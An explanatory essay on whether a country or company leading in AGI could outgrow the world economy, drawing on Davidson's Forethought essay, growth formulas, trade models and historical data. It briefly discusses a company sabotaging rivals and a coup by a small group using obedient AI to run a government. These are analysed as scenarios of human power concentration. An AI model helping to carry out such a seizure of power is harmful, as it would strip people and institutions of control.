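# Could a country that leads in AGI outgrow the rest of the world?

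## How a country's share of world output rises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work humans do. In some forecasts, the first country to develop it grows so much faster than its rivals that it ends up producing nearly all of the world's output. On that view, a country could gain a decisive advantage over all others through economic growth, without attacking anyone.

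The usual term for such an advantage is "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has one if its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The obvious route is military dominance. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson examines an economic route, which would require no aggression and break no international norm. He argues that growth after AGI would lead to faster growth, so the largest economy would pull further and further ahead. He leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop this.

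Bostrom's definition doesn't include a number. A reasonable threshold for overwhelming preponderance is 90% of world output, though some authors use 99% or a 100-fold gap.

For centuries most economies grew at similarly slow rates, until the Industrial Revolution sped up growth in the countries that industrialised, which historians call the Great Divergence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the US president's Council of Economic Advisers asked whether AI would bring a second one. The Council limited its estimates to AI that can do some human tasks and treated AGI, which it defines as AI that can perform all the intellectual tasks humans can, as a separate case. It notes that people dispute the definition and that some versions require only "many but not all" human tasks. In the Forethought essay, Davidson uses AGI to cover the automation of physical labour as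 well. This matters for growth because a country with unlimited AI software engineers but no robots would still need people to lay its cables and run its factories.

### Measuring the size of an economy

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Goods used to make other goods, such as the steel in a car, aren't counted separately because the price of the final product already includes their value. A country's share of world output is its GDP divided by world GDP.

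Each country reports GDP in its own currency, so comparing countries requires converting the figures. One common method uses market exchange rates, the rates at which banks and traders swap currencies. The other uses purchasing power parity (PPP). Tim Callen's *Purchasing Power Parity*, a primer from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), defines PPP as the rate at which one country's currency would have to convert into another's to buy the same goods and services in each.

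Which country ranks first depends on the method. At market exchange rates, the United States will produce $32.64 trillion in 2026 and China $21.55 trillion, out of a world total of $128 trillion, according to the October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), as charted in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). The same IMF data put the European Union at $22.8 trillion. At PPP, China's share of world output in 2025 was well above that of the United States, according to the IMF's April *Statistical Appendix* (2026), which lists the euro area (11.4%) but not the whole EU. The Council of Economic Advisers put the EU at 14% of world GDP in 2025. That is consistent with the PPP measure, since the EU's 2026 output of about $30.9 trillion at PPP is 13.9% of the $222.8 trillion that the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* projected for the world in April.

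| | Share of world output at market exchange rates, 2026 | Share of world output at PPP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.5% | 14.6% |
| European Union | 17.8% | about 14% |
| China | 16.8% | 19.6% |

The rankings differ because price levels vary between countries. Suppose a haircut costs $30 in the United States and the equivalent of $10 in China. At market exchange rates, the American haircut adds three times as much to GDP, although the service is the same. PPP counts the two equally. Trade tends to even out the prices of goods that cross borders, but haircuts, housing and bus rides can't be shipped, and they are cheaper in poorer countries. The World Bank's *ICP 2021*, which reports on an international comparison of 176 economies, states that PPP comparisons reflect only volumes of output, while market-rate comparisons mix volumes with price levels. Converting at market rates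 raises North America's share by nearly ten percentage points because prices there are high. The American and Chinese shares in the table imply that prices in China are roughly half the American level.

PPP figures are less precise than they look, because statisticians estimate them from samples of prices. The World Bank warns of sampling, measurement and classification errors. In the 2021 comparison, China had 18.9% of world output and the United States 15.5%. The EU had 15.2%, according to NSI's *EU represented 15.2% of the world's GDP in 2021*, a notice from Bulgaria's statistical institute. The gap of 0.3 points between the United States and the EU deserves little weight, but China's lead of more than three points over both is more reliable.

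Whether to compare output at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP) depends on what the leading country wants to do with its output. A government that buys foreign chips, machines or companies pays at market rates. If it builds ships at home with domestic labour and materials, PPP better indicates how many it can afford. Forethought starts the United States at about 25% of world output, its share at market rates.

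### The share formula

Let L be the leader's output and R the output of the rest of the world. The leader's share is s = L/(L + R), and everyone else's is 1 − s = R/(L + R). Divide the first by the second and the total cancels:

s/(1 − s) = L/R

The left-hand side is the share written as odds. A share of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and a share of 90% is odds of 9 to 1.

Now let the leader grow at a constant rate g and the rest of the world at a constant rate h. After t years the leader's output is L × e^(gt) and the rest of the world's is R × e^(ht). Their ratio has therefore changed by a factor of e^((g − h)t). The difference g − h is the growth differential, the leader's annual growth rate minus that of the economies on the other side of the comparison, in percentage points. So the whole rule is:

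s/(1 − s) after t years = s/(1 − s) today × e^(differential × t)

The number of years a country takes to reach a given share equals the natural logarithm of the target odds divided by today's odds, all divided by the differential. Starting from 25%, the leader's odds must rise 3-fold to reach 50%, 27-fold to reach 90% and 297-fold to reach 99%. The logarithms of those factors are about 1.10, 3.30 and 5.69. At a differential of 2 points, or 0.02, the leader would reach those shares in about 55, 165 and 285 years.

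| Growth differential | Years from 25% to 50% | Years from 25% to 90% | Years from 25% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 110 | 330 | 569 |
| 2 points | 55 | 165 | 285 |
| 5 points | 22 | 66 | 114 |
| 10 points | 11 | 33 | 57 |
| 16 points | 7 | 21 | 36 |
| 30 points | 4 | 11 | 19 |

These times assume that the rest of the world keeps growing as it did before. The IMF forecasts world growth of 3.1% in 2026 (Fortune, *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns*, 2026). If the rest of the world grows at about that rate, a leader with a differential of 2 points would grow at about 5% a year. With a differential of 16 points, it would grow at about 19% a year, which would double its economy in less than four years.

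The leader's share can rise without the rest of the world getting poorer. If the leader's annual growth rate is 16 percentage points higher, it reaches 90% of world output in 21 years. Over that time, the rest of the world nearly doubles its output at its old growth rate, but its share falls from 75% to 10% because the leader's output grows about 50-fold.

The formula assumes continuous growth, while official statistics use year-on-year rates. With annual rates of 19.1% and 3.1%, the three times in the 16-point row become about 8, 23 and 39 years. If the United States starts from its PPP share of 14.6%, every time in the 2-point row rises by 33 years, and every time in the 16-point row by about four. The choice between market rates and PPP therefore has little effect on the answer when the growth differential is high.

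A growth gap of around 2 points a year is well within historical experience. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, the EU's share of world GDP fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025. European output didn't collapse over those 45 years. By the formula, the fall in share corresponds to the EU growing about 1.8 points a year more slowly than the rest of the world.

### Why the differential has to last

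If both sides grow at the same rate, whatever that rate is, the differential is zero, the exponential term equals 1 and the share stays constant. In Forethought's example, if American GDP is eight times British GDP and both economies grow equally fast for a century, American GDP will still be eight times as large, whether the rate is 2% or 20% a year. AGI could therefore make the whole world grow explosively without changing any country's share.

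A temporary lead in growth raises a country's share of world output only while the lead lasts. If the leader grows 16 percentage points a year faster than the others for five years, and they then match its growth rate, its share rises from 25% to about 43% and stays there. A one-off gain in the level of output, which is what most economic studies of AI estimate, also raises the share to a new level and leaves it there. The Council of Economic Advisers collected estimates of such gains for the United States. The largest, from a study that assumes AI replaces only part of human labour, was 45% over ten years. If only the United States had that gain, its share would rise from 25% to about 33%.

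To reach 90% of world output, a leader has to outgrow every large rival, not just the average of the rest of the world. If China matched American growth from now on while every other economy fell further behind, the American share at market exchange rates would approach 60% but never exceed it. That is the United States' share of the two countries' combined output today.

All of this assumes exponential growth, meaning growth at a constant percentage rate. An economy growing this way doubles at regular intervals, which Forethought estimates have been roughly 30 years in recent history. Under superexponential growth, the percentage rate rises over time, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. For example, an economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth, 12 years at 6% and 6 years at 12%.

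Davidson illustrates superexponential growth with a curve on which the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy:

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant that sets the pace. An economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Two countries can therefore follow the same equation, with the same k, and still grow at different rates because one started out larger. The differential between their growth rates then widens every year. If economies grew this way, the table, which holds the differential fixed, would overstate how long the leader needs.

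### Output per head, and who earns the income

Total output and output per head can rank countries very differently. In the IMF figures for 2025, the United States has 14.6% of world output at PPP and 4.3% of the population, so its output per head is about 3.4 times the world average. *The World in PPP* (2026), from the economic advisory council of India's prime minister (EAC-PM), also ranks the United States second to China in total output and puts its output per head at more than three times the world average. China has 19.6% of output and 17.5% of the population, so its output per head is only slightly above average. India's is less than half the average.

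Total output matters more than output per head for strategic advantage. Luxembourg is far richer per head than China but cannot build a large navy. But output per head shows how strange a world dominated by one economy would be. If the United States produced 90% of world output with its present share of the population, its output per head would be about 200 times that of everyone else. Today the ratio is a little under 4. If China produced 90% instead, the ratio would be about 42, because China has four times as many people. Gaps that large are hard to imagine while humans do most of the work. They are easier to imagine if machines can replace human workers, since a country could then add to its workforce by building more machines.

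GDP also counts output in the country where it is produced, even if the income goes elsewhere. Gross national income (GNI) is GDP plus what residents earn from work and property abroad, minus what foreigners earn from work and property at home. If an American company owns a factory in Germany, the factory's output counts toward German GDP, but the profits count toward American GNI.

AGI could make the gap between a country's GDP and its GNI much larger. Forethought describes American AI systems instructing German workers on how to use existing German factories to build better machines, including robots. If a single American company controlled the AI, it could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains, but if several competed, most of the gains might go to the German firms. Fees that German firms paid for AI services run from the United States would count as American exports and so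 add to American GDP. If Americans bought the German factories, the profits would add to American GNI, but the output would still count as German GDP. American investors could therefore own much of the world's new industry while their country's share of world output barely rose.

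## The case that the leading economy would outgrow all others

A country today can spend its output on factories and research, but it has to wait for its population to grow to get more workers. In the Forethought essay, Davidson argues that AGI would remove this limit. Once machines can do both mental and physical work, a country can spend its output on machine workers, then spend the extra output they produce on more of them. Growth would then accelerate, and the largest economy would grow fastest.

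### Why growth would speed up

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) gives a formula for production after AGI:

Y = A × F(K, L + M)

Y is output and A is the level of technology. K is ordinary capital, such as buildings and tools. L is human labour, and M is machine labour, which consists of computing power and robots. F is the rule that turns capital and labour into output. The formula adds M to L on the assumption that a machine can replace a worker in any job. A country without AGI that doubles its factories but not its workforce ends up with idle factories. AGI lets it double K and M together, so a shortage of workers no longer limits output.

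This makes growth faster, but it doesn't by itself make growth accelerate. If twice the capital and twice the labour produce exactly twice the output, an economy that reinvests a fixed fraction of its output grows at a constant rate. Every country could then grow at 20% a year and keep its share of world output. Davidson's argument requires the growth rate to rise as the economy gets bigger, and better technology could cause this. A larger economy can run more AI researchers, whose discoveries raise A, so doubling the inputs more than doubles output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that twice as many factories would make twice as many products, and more than twice as many if the larger population of AI systems improves efficiency at all.

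Doubling every machine and worker might not quite double output, for instance because good land is scarce. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) tests how much this matters, using standard models in which research drives growth. In these models, β is the percentage by which output rises when capital and labour both rise by 1%, so β would be 1 if doubling both exactly doubled output. The paper finds that growth still accelerates with a β as low as 0.68, because research raises productivity enough to offset the shortfall.

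Economists call this kind of growth hyperbolic. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews the economic literature and finds support for it, but also a wide range of views. Some of the support is historical. In 2000, Robin Hanson found that models of very long-run growth pointed to a possible explosion around the middle of this century. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

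### The equation and a worked example

In Davidson's equation, an economy's growth rate is k times its output:

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

With k = 0.03, an economy of size 1 grows at 3% a year and an economy of size 2 at 6%. If output starts at Y₀, the initial growth rate is kY₀. As time t passes, kY₀t rises steadily from zero, so the denominator, 1 − kY₀t, falls steadily from 1. Output is Y₀ divided by this shrinking number, so it rises slowly at first and then very steeply.

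Suppose a leader has size 1.5 and a follower has size 1, both with k = 0.03. They don't trade or learn from each other.

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 4.5% | 1.0 | 3.0% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 8.2% | 1.4 | 4.3% | 1.9 |
| 15 | 4.6 | 14% | 1.8 | 5.5% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 15 | 45% | 2.5 | 7.5% | 6 |
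| 22 | 150 | 450% | 2.9 | 8.8% | 51 |

The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's barely changes for the first decade. It then rises from 2.5 to 6 in five years and from 6 to 51 in the next two. The follower grows quickly by historical standards, nearly tripling its output in 22 years, but still ends up with only about 2% of the two economies' combined output.

After 22.2 years the leader's denominator reaches zero and the equation gives infinite output. This is a mathematical artefact, since a real economy has limited energy and materials and its growth must slow at some point. The argument only requires growth to keep accelerating until the gap is very large. In the example, the leader reaches 90% of the two countries' combined output after 20.8 years, when it has grown 16-fold and is doubling about every eight months. It reaches 99% after growing 196-fold, when it is doubling about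 every three weeks.

The same result follows from a curve that never becomes infinite. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses E(t) = e^(tⁿ), where n is greater than 1, and puts the leader a fixed time c ahead on the curve. With n = 2 and c = 1, the leader's economy is about 20 times as large as the follower's at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2. If n were 1, growth would be exponential and the ratio would stay at about 2.7.

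Davidson also describes the lead in years. At 3% growth, a country that is 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead, because the rival needs that long to grow by half. If both countries follow the same accelerating path, the rival reaches each level of output 14 years after the leader. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, making the leader 128 times as large as its rival. This version is less demanding than the worked example because growth could level off at one doubling every two years, as long as it stayed there for the full 14 years. Davidson thinks output could double much faster, perhaps in weeks, as technology approaches its limits.

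In the equation, growth responds strongly to size. If the response were weaker, the leader would pull ahead much more slowly. For example, if doubling an economy raised its growth rate by only a quarter and the follower again started at 3%, the leader would take about 79 years to reach 90% of combined output, compared with 21 in the earlier example. Neither figure is a forecast, since AGI would presumably raise the starting growth rate as well.

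Both countries in the example also have the same k, but real countries might not. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that authoritarian countries could expand their industry faster, because they can reinvest more of their output and are more willing to ignore environmental rules. That would give them a higher k in the equation. A k that is 50% higher would exactly offset a starting size that is a third smaller, so even in Davidson's model, the largest economy isn't certain to outgrow the others.

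### Why trade raises the requirement to more than half

The example assumes that each country grows using only what it produces itself. Countries that trade can draw on each other's machines, materials and ideas, so their combined output determines how fast they grow. Davidson concludes that bigger trading blocs, rather than bigger countries, would grow faster. If the United States had 25% of world output and every country got AGI at the same time, the others could form a trading bloc with the remaining 75%. Suppose that bloc started out growing 3% a year and the United States, a third of its size, 1%. The equation implies that the American share would fall from 25% to under 5% in 30 years.

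To outgrow everyone else, a country therefore needs more than half of world output. It could then stop trading and still pull ahead. Threatening to stop might be enough, because a country that would pull ahead without trade can insist on terms that protect its lead. A country with 25% of world output can't make that threat, and Davidson thinks it would most likely end up with a bargain that leaves everyone's share unchanged. He points out that a century of trade hasn't given the United States a majority of world output.

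A bare majority wouldn't be worth much, however. If two economies follow Davidson's equation with the same k, the leader has to grow by this factor to reach a given share:

(target odds − 1)/(starting odds − 1)

A 90% target means odds of 9 to 1, so the numerator is 8. As the starting share approaches half, the denominator approaches zero and the required growth becomes very large.

| Leader's starting share | Growth needed to reach 90% | Growth needed to reach 99% |
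|---|---|---|
| 51% | 196-fold | 2,400-fold |
| 55% | 36-fold | 441-fold |
| 60% | 16-fold | 196-fold |
| 73% | 4.8-fold | 59-fold |

A country with 51% of world output would have to double its economy more than seven times to reach 90%. Its growth would have to keep accelerating throughout, without other countries catching up or physical limits slowing it down. A country starting with 73% would need fewer than three doublings.

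Davidson sees two ways to get past half of world output. A single country might do it through its lead in AI, since countries wouldn't all get AGI at once. He thinks this is plausible for the United States, and for China if China leads, especially if advanced AI requires a massive industrial build-out. Alternatively, several countries could form a bloc. Forethought counts about 25% of world output for the United States, 15% for the EU, 4% for Japan, 3% for the United Kingdom, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia, which adds up to just over 50%.

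That total depends on the measure. At purchasing power parity (PPP), the United States and the EU together have less than 29% of world output. Adding Davidson's full 10.5% for the other four countries still leaves the bloc below 40%. PPP is arguably the better measure here, because each economy would build its machines at home. The allies would then need a substantial gain from AI before cutting off everyone else became viable.

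A bloc could also break up. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the original bloc. Davidson suggests they might join anyway, either accepting the risk or using AI to make binding promises not to split. He finds two other reasons more convincing. A shared ideology could hold allies together, and a single country has a government that can stop part of its economy from breaking away.

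He accepts that cutting off trade would be costly, since no country makes everything it needs. But if output is doubling every year or faster, a country could recover its losses quickly. He thinks a government might accept briefly slower growth in return for lasting dominance. The country could also reduce its trade gradually, so that its output never fell.

### How far Britain's rise supports the argument

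Davidson uses the Industrial Revolution to argue that a leading country could pass half of world output. He writes that Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. In his footnotes, he multiplies the current ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, 1:3, by eight to get 8:3, or 73% of world output. The same calculation takes China's ratio from 1:4 to 8:4, or two thirds of world output.

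According to the footnotes, Britain's share rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. More than half of those four centuries came before the Industrial Revolution. This table shows when the increase took place, using the economist Angus Maddison's historical estimates, at PPP, from *The World Economy, 1-2001 AD* (2003).

| Year | UK share of world GDP | UK share of world population | UK output per head, as a multiple of the world average |
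|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1% | 0.9% | 1.3 |
| 1700 | 2.9% | 1.4% | 2.0 |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 2.0% | 2.6 |
| 1870 | 9.0% | 2.5% | 3.6 |
| 1913 | 8.2% | 2.5% | 3.2 |

Britain's share of world output rose about 2.5-fold between 1500 and 1700, before the Industrial Revolution, and about 3.1-fold between 1700 and 1870, the period that includes it. Multiplying American output by 3.1 instead of eight gives the United States 51% of world output. From there, its economy would need to grow nearly 200-fold to reach 90%.

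The figure for 1500 is also poorly supported. Maddison warns that estimates for the centuries before 1820 involve more conjecture. Broadberry (2020), in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, describes much of the pre-1870 data in Maddison's earlier dataset as "guesstimation". Maddison's world totals depend on countries with far thinner records than Britain's, so the eightfold rise is a rough figure even for the period it covers.

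Population growth accounts for about half of the increase. Between 1700 and 1870, Britain's share of the world's people rose about 1.7-fold, while its output per head rose about 1.8-fold relative to the world average. If the United States matched only the gain in output per head, its share of world output would reach about 37%. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, similarly finds that most of the growth in Britain's total output over this period came from increases in labour, capital and other inputs, with population growth the main cause. Better technology mattered much more for output per head, which rose by only 0.48% a year.

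This doesn't necessarily count against Davidson. Britain gained share partly by adding workers, and in his argument a country with AGI also adds workers, by building them. It could build them much faster than a human population can grow. But its gain in share would then depend on how quickly it could build machines compared with its rivals, and eighteenth-century British birth rates don't help us estimate that.

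The empire's contribution is harder to measure. Maddison lists India separately, with 12.1% of world GDP in 1870, so the British figure doesn't include the output of its largest colony. But Broadberry reports the economic historian Robert Allen's view that success in trade, helped by a growing global empire, raised demand for British labour and kept wages up as the population grew. GDP tables can't separate that effect from that of new machines. To the extent that Britain gained its markets by conquest, its rise is a poor precedent for a route to dominance that requires no aggression.

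Britain's advantage in growth was also small. From 1820 to 1870 its economy grew by 2.05% a year and the world economy by 0.93%. With the same advantage of about 1.1 points, the United States would need about a century to go from 25% to half of world output. Britain's share later declined as other countries industrialised, falling to 3.2% by 2001. The British case shows that the first country to adopt a major technology can gain share for many decades, but it offers little support for the figure of 70%.

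Maddison estimates that the American share of world GDP rose from 1.8% in 1820 to 27.3% in 1950, a larger rise than Britain's. Over the same period, the country's share of world population rose sixfold as settlers and immigrants filled much of a continent, and by 1950 war had damaged most of its competitors.

### Could a small country do it?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks Davidson's requirements are too strict. In an exchange with Davidson about the essay, he argued that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a big enough head start and other countries didn't attack it or impose a very strong embargo. He thought a lead of years would definitely be enough and a lead of months might be.

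He starts from the speed of progress during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve AI. If technology advances at 100 times its normal pace, a six-month lead equals 50 years of ordinary progress. Rivals without comparable AI would still be studying and copying the leader's products at human speed, so whatever they copied would already be obsolete. The leader could sell software, drugs, films and consulting to the rest of the world, spend the income on raw materials, and build factories that make robots and more factories. By the time others had similar AI, the leader might own more than half of the world's physical capital, weighted by how useful it is for further growth. From then on, Davidson's own argument would apply.

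A country with a large enough head start therefore doesn't need to begin with a large economy, but it does need to grow extremely fast. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and the rest of the world's output stays constant during that time. A country with 1% of world output would have to grow 99-fold to match everyone else, which means doubling about every four weeks. The United States, starting from 25%, would only have to triple its output, which means doubling every four months or slightly less. With a one-year lead, each doubling could take twice as long.

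Kokotajlo's example was Israel with 5% of the world's AI computing power. He conceded that the United States, with more than ten times as much, would probably catch up quickly, so the example works only if something keeps Israel six months ahead. He also said that a small country would eventually have to conquer territory or expand into space to stop the rest of the world from catching up, which would make any economic lead it gained peacefully on Earth temporary.

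Davidson agreed that a country could outgrow the world if it acquired more than half of the useful physical capital before others caught up in AI, but he doubted that factories and robots would double fast enough. He expects the rapid gains from improving AI software to run out eventually, after which rivals would get roughly equal AI. If industrial growth then took many more years, rivals would have time to recover. Kokotajlo expects rapid industrial growth to be well under way before the lead in software disappears. Neither had direct evidence on how fast a robot economy would double, and Kokotajlo described *AI 2027* as an "extremely unconfident best guess".

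### Could a single company do it?

Kokotajlo thinks one company could outgrow the rest of the world by the same method. Davidson considers this less likely than a country doing it, but "surprisingly plausible". In Forethought's version, the company first gets a temporary monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might automate AI research before anyone else, then use its better systems to attract investment and buy most of the world's AI computing power. It might also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its competitors. Since AI would by then do far more mental work than people, the company would control nearly all of the world's mental labour.

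The company would still need machines and buildings to produce anything physical. Davidson estimates that the world's productive capital is worth $400 trillion, based on world GDP of about $100 trillion and four dollars of capital for each dollar of annual output. Even spending $1 trillion a year wouldn't buy enough of it, so the company would have to use the capital it had to build more before another company matched its AI.

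Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months left. If the capital doubles every month, it grows 512-fold (2⁹), to $512 trillion, more than the $400 trillion elsewhere. The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. If the capital doubles every three months, the company ends up with $8 trillion. If it doubles every year, roughly what Davidson expects immediately after AGI, the company ends up with about $1.7 trillion, which is why he originally bet against the company outgrowing the rest of the world.

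The requirement is less extreme if growth accelerates. Suppose the growth rate rises continuously, doubling each time the company's capital grows eightfold. The company could then start at a rate that would double its capital in about 2.4 months and still pass $400 trillion in nine months.

Davidson later added a correction to the essay. He had measured the company's lead from when it developed AGI, and he now thinks it should be measured from just after the software intelligence explosion, when rapid improvements to AI software end. Until then, a rival that reached AGI would still be far behind. By the later date, the company would have much more capable AI and would have had longer to develop robots, so its capital might double faster. The correction made him think success was more plausible, but after building a simple model of the race, he still expected the company to fail. The most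 plausible path to success he could find had a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital, and robots that doubled in about a month at first and then faster. Reaching $400 trillion in that time would take 10 to 11 doublings, or one every 17 days on average.

A company would have some advantages over a country, because it can coordinate its decisions more easily and refuse sales that would help its competitors. But its own government would have to let it build an industrial base that could produce weapons on a huge scale. Davidson expects strong pressure to intervene on national security grounds, and he thinks it is plausible but unlikely that a company would outgrow the world.

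### Davidson's verdict

Davidson calls the essay speculative and says his conclusions are tentative. He finds the argument from accelerating growth "pretty strong", particularly for a trading bloc, and thinks the country leading in AGI could plausibly end up with more than half of world output. His main doubt is whether other countries would copy the leader's technology quickly enough to keep up.

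He tentatively concludes that the leading country, whether the United States or China, likely could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It would have to block sales that would make it richer in the short run. American companies would want to make those sales, and many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their existing export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. Another route is a coup by a small group that uses obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy. He doesn't know whether either would happen, and he is "pretty unsure" whether the spread of technology would keep the United States, or a bloc it led, below 90% of world output.

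## The case that trade would spread the gains

In Davidson's argument, the leading country outgrows everyone else by keeping its technology at home. But its AI companies would earn more by selling abroad. An AI system that can design a better robot still needs a factory to build it, and most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside any one country. If the leader's companies sell AI to foreign factories, output abroad rises too, and the leader's share of world output may stay well below 90%.

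### Why AI would earn more abroad

Davidson himself makes much of this case in the Forethought essay. He argues that cognitive labour strongly complements manual labour, machines and materials, meaning that more of one makes the others more valuable. A country with a huge supply of AI and a limited number of factories would soon run short of useful things for the AI to do at home. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if the United States has a big lead.

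A small example shows what is at stake. Suppose output is the square root of cognitive labour multiplied by physical inputs:

Y = √(C × P)

The United States starts with one factory and one unit of cognitive labour, and the rest of the world starts with three of each, so their outputs are 1 and 3. AI then gives the United States another 96 units of cognitive labour. It can use them all at home, or sell 72 abroad so that every factory in the world has the same amount of cognitive labour. If it sells them, foreign buyers are assumed to pay exactly what each unit adds to their output.

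| | US output | Rest of the world's output | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| AI kept at home | 9.8 | 3 | 77% |
| AI sold abroad | 12.2 | 7.8 | 61% |

Selling AI abroad raises American output by about a quarter compared with keeping it at home, because fees from abroad count as exports, and it more than doubles output in the rest of the world. But it also lowers America's share of world output, so a country should sell its AI only if it cares more about its total output than its share.

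Trade figures support the claim that AI's physical inputs are widely spread. *Mapping AI Economic Complexity* (2026) covers 103 types of goods that AI depends on, with exports worth $2.82 trillion in 2023. Countries outside the top five exporters supplied 45% of that. Japan specialises in 64 of the goods and China in 66. The goods make up a smaller share of American exports than of world exports. However, many of them also have uses outside AI. Export figures also leave out what a country makes for its own use, so they probably understate American capacity.

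Trade can also raise incomes in countries that never use the leader's AI. In the model that Acemoglu and Ventura (2002) present in *The World Income Distribution*, a country that builds up capital faster than others has more to sell, so the price of its exports falls and investing there becomes less profitable. Its demand for foreign goods also rises, which makes investment elsewhere more profitable. Even a small amount of trade in the model eventually brings every country to the same growth rate, although some remain much richer than others. They estimate that growing one percentage point faster goes with a fall of 0.6 points in the price of a country's exports relative to its imports.

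If a 1% fall in the price of the leader's exports raises the quantity that foreigners buy by about 2%, the leader has to halve its prices to sell four times as much, so its revenue only doubles. At market exchange rates, its share of world output would rise by much less than its share of physical production.

The argument depends on countries making different goods. Acemoglu and Ventura point out that if foreign and domestic goods were perfect substitutes, a country could expand without lowering its export prices. A leader with AGI and robots might be able to make almost everything its partners make, and it might keep investing for strategic reasons even when returns fall. Their model is better evidence about the past few decades than about a fully automated economy.

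### American AI in German factories

In Davidson's example, German factories use American AI to build better machines. Suppose one factory adds $100 million of value a year and pays $60 million of that in wages. With American AI, it adds $300 million before paying for the AI, and wages stay the same. The table shows how much this factory contributes to Germany's output (GDP) and to German residents' income (GNI), and how much the United States gains.

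| | AI fee | German GDP | German GNI | US GDP | US GNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | none | $100m | $100m | 0 | 0 |
| German owner, competing AI firms | $20m | $280m | $280m | $20m | $20m |
| German owner, AI monopoly | $190m | $110m | $110m | $190m | $190m |
| American owner, competing AI firms | $20m | $280m | $60m | $20m | $240m |

Competition keeps the fee close to the cost of running the AI, while a monopolist can charge nearly the full value the AI adds. The fee reduces German GDP as well as German income, so a factory in Germany protects the country's share of world output only if the AI is cheap.

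In the last row, the factory still adds $280 million to German GDP, but Germans earn less from it than they did before the AI arrived, because $220 million of profit goes to Americans. The table leaves out tax and whatever the former owners earn by investing the money from the sale. A 30% tax on the profit would keep $66 million in Germany, and Davidson notes that governments could tax production on their territory regardless of who owned it.

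Where the first robots are built also affects where later ones are built. In Davidson's scenario, factories around the world build the first generation, those robots build the next generation nearby, and so on. Suppose a quarter of the robots start in the United States and the number doubles every year everywhere. After ten years there are about a thousand times as many robots, and a quarter of them are still American. But a small difference in speed can change that share. If the number of American robots doubles every ten months while the number elsewhere still doubles every year, the American share reaches 57% after ten years.

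*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) argues that production needing little human labour could move between countries much more easily, for example to avoid taxes or regulation. American AI companies would work with German factories partly because Germany has skilled workers to run them. Once robots can do that work, the owners could build the next factory in Texas. The current location of industry is a good guide to where the first few generations of robots would be built, but a weaker one for much later generations.

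### When buying AI lowers a country's income

Some countries that buy AI could lose from the trade. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models a country that imports AI agents. An accounting firm that replaces staff with a foreign agent can serve more clients per paid hour, but its clients are all local, and part of what they pay now goes abroad. The country has to earn that money through exports.

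Assume that trade is balanced and that there are no taxes on AI. The country's income E is then:

E = (1 − μ_T) × Y_T / (γ_T + γ_N × μ_N)

Y_T is the output of industries that can export. The μ terms are the fractions of revenue that go to foreign AI suppliers, in exporting industries (T) and in local services (N). The γ terms are the fractions of residents' spending that go to each. Suppose residents spend 30% on tradable goods and 50% on local services that can use AI. If local services start paying foreign AI suppliers 10% of revenue, the denominator rises from 0.30 to 0.35, and income falls by 14% unless exporting industries produce 17% more.

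Exporters that adopt AI can expand and earn the money to pay for it, so AI for exporters doesn't have to be as cheap as AI for local services. Using figures for Brazil, Levy Yeyati calculates how much a supplier can charge before further use of AI lowers the country's output, measured at constant prices. Even if the AI costs almost nothing to run, the limit is about 15% of the cost of the human labour it replaces in local services and about 66% in exporting industries.

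These limits apply only once wages have fallen so far that some displaced workers stop working. People may also be able to buy more even as the country's income falls, because AI makes services cheaper. The model keeps the country's stock of buildings and machines fixed, so it leaves out Davidson's robots. It therefore fits the next few years better than a world with AGI. Still, it suggests that Germany, which could sell more machines, would gain far more from trade than a country that used AI mainly to replace its own accountants and call-centre workers.

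Dependence could also grow. Levy Yeyati points out that if local firms lose the ability to do the work themselves, foreign suppliers can charge more when contracts are renewed.

### Foreign suppliers and what stays scarce

The leader would depend on other countries too. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest patterns on computer chips. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, report that almost every advanced AI chip relies on these machines. The laser alone has 457,329 parts. Nikon and Canon spent billions of dollars trying and failing to develop rival machines. Other steps are nearly as concentrated. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and South Korea leads in the memory that AI chips need.

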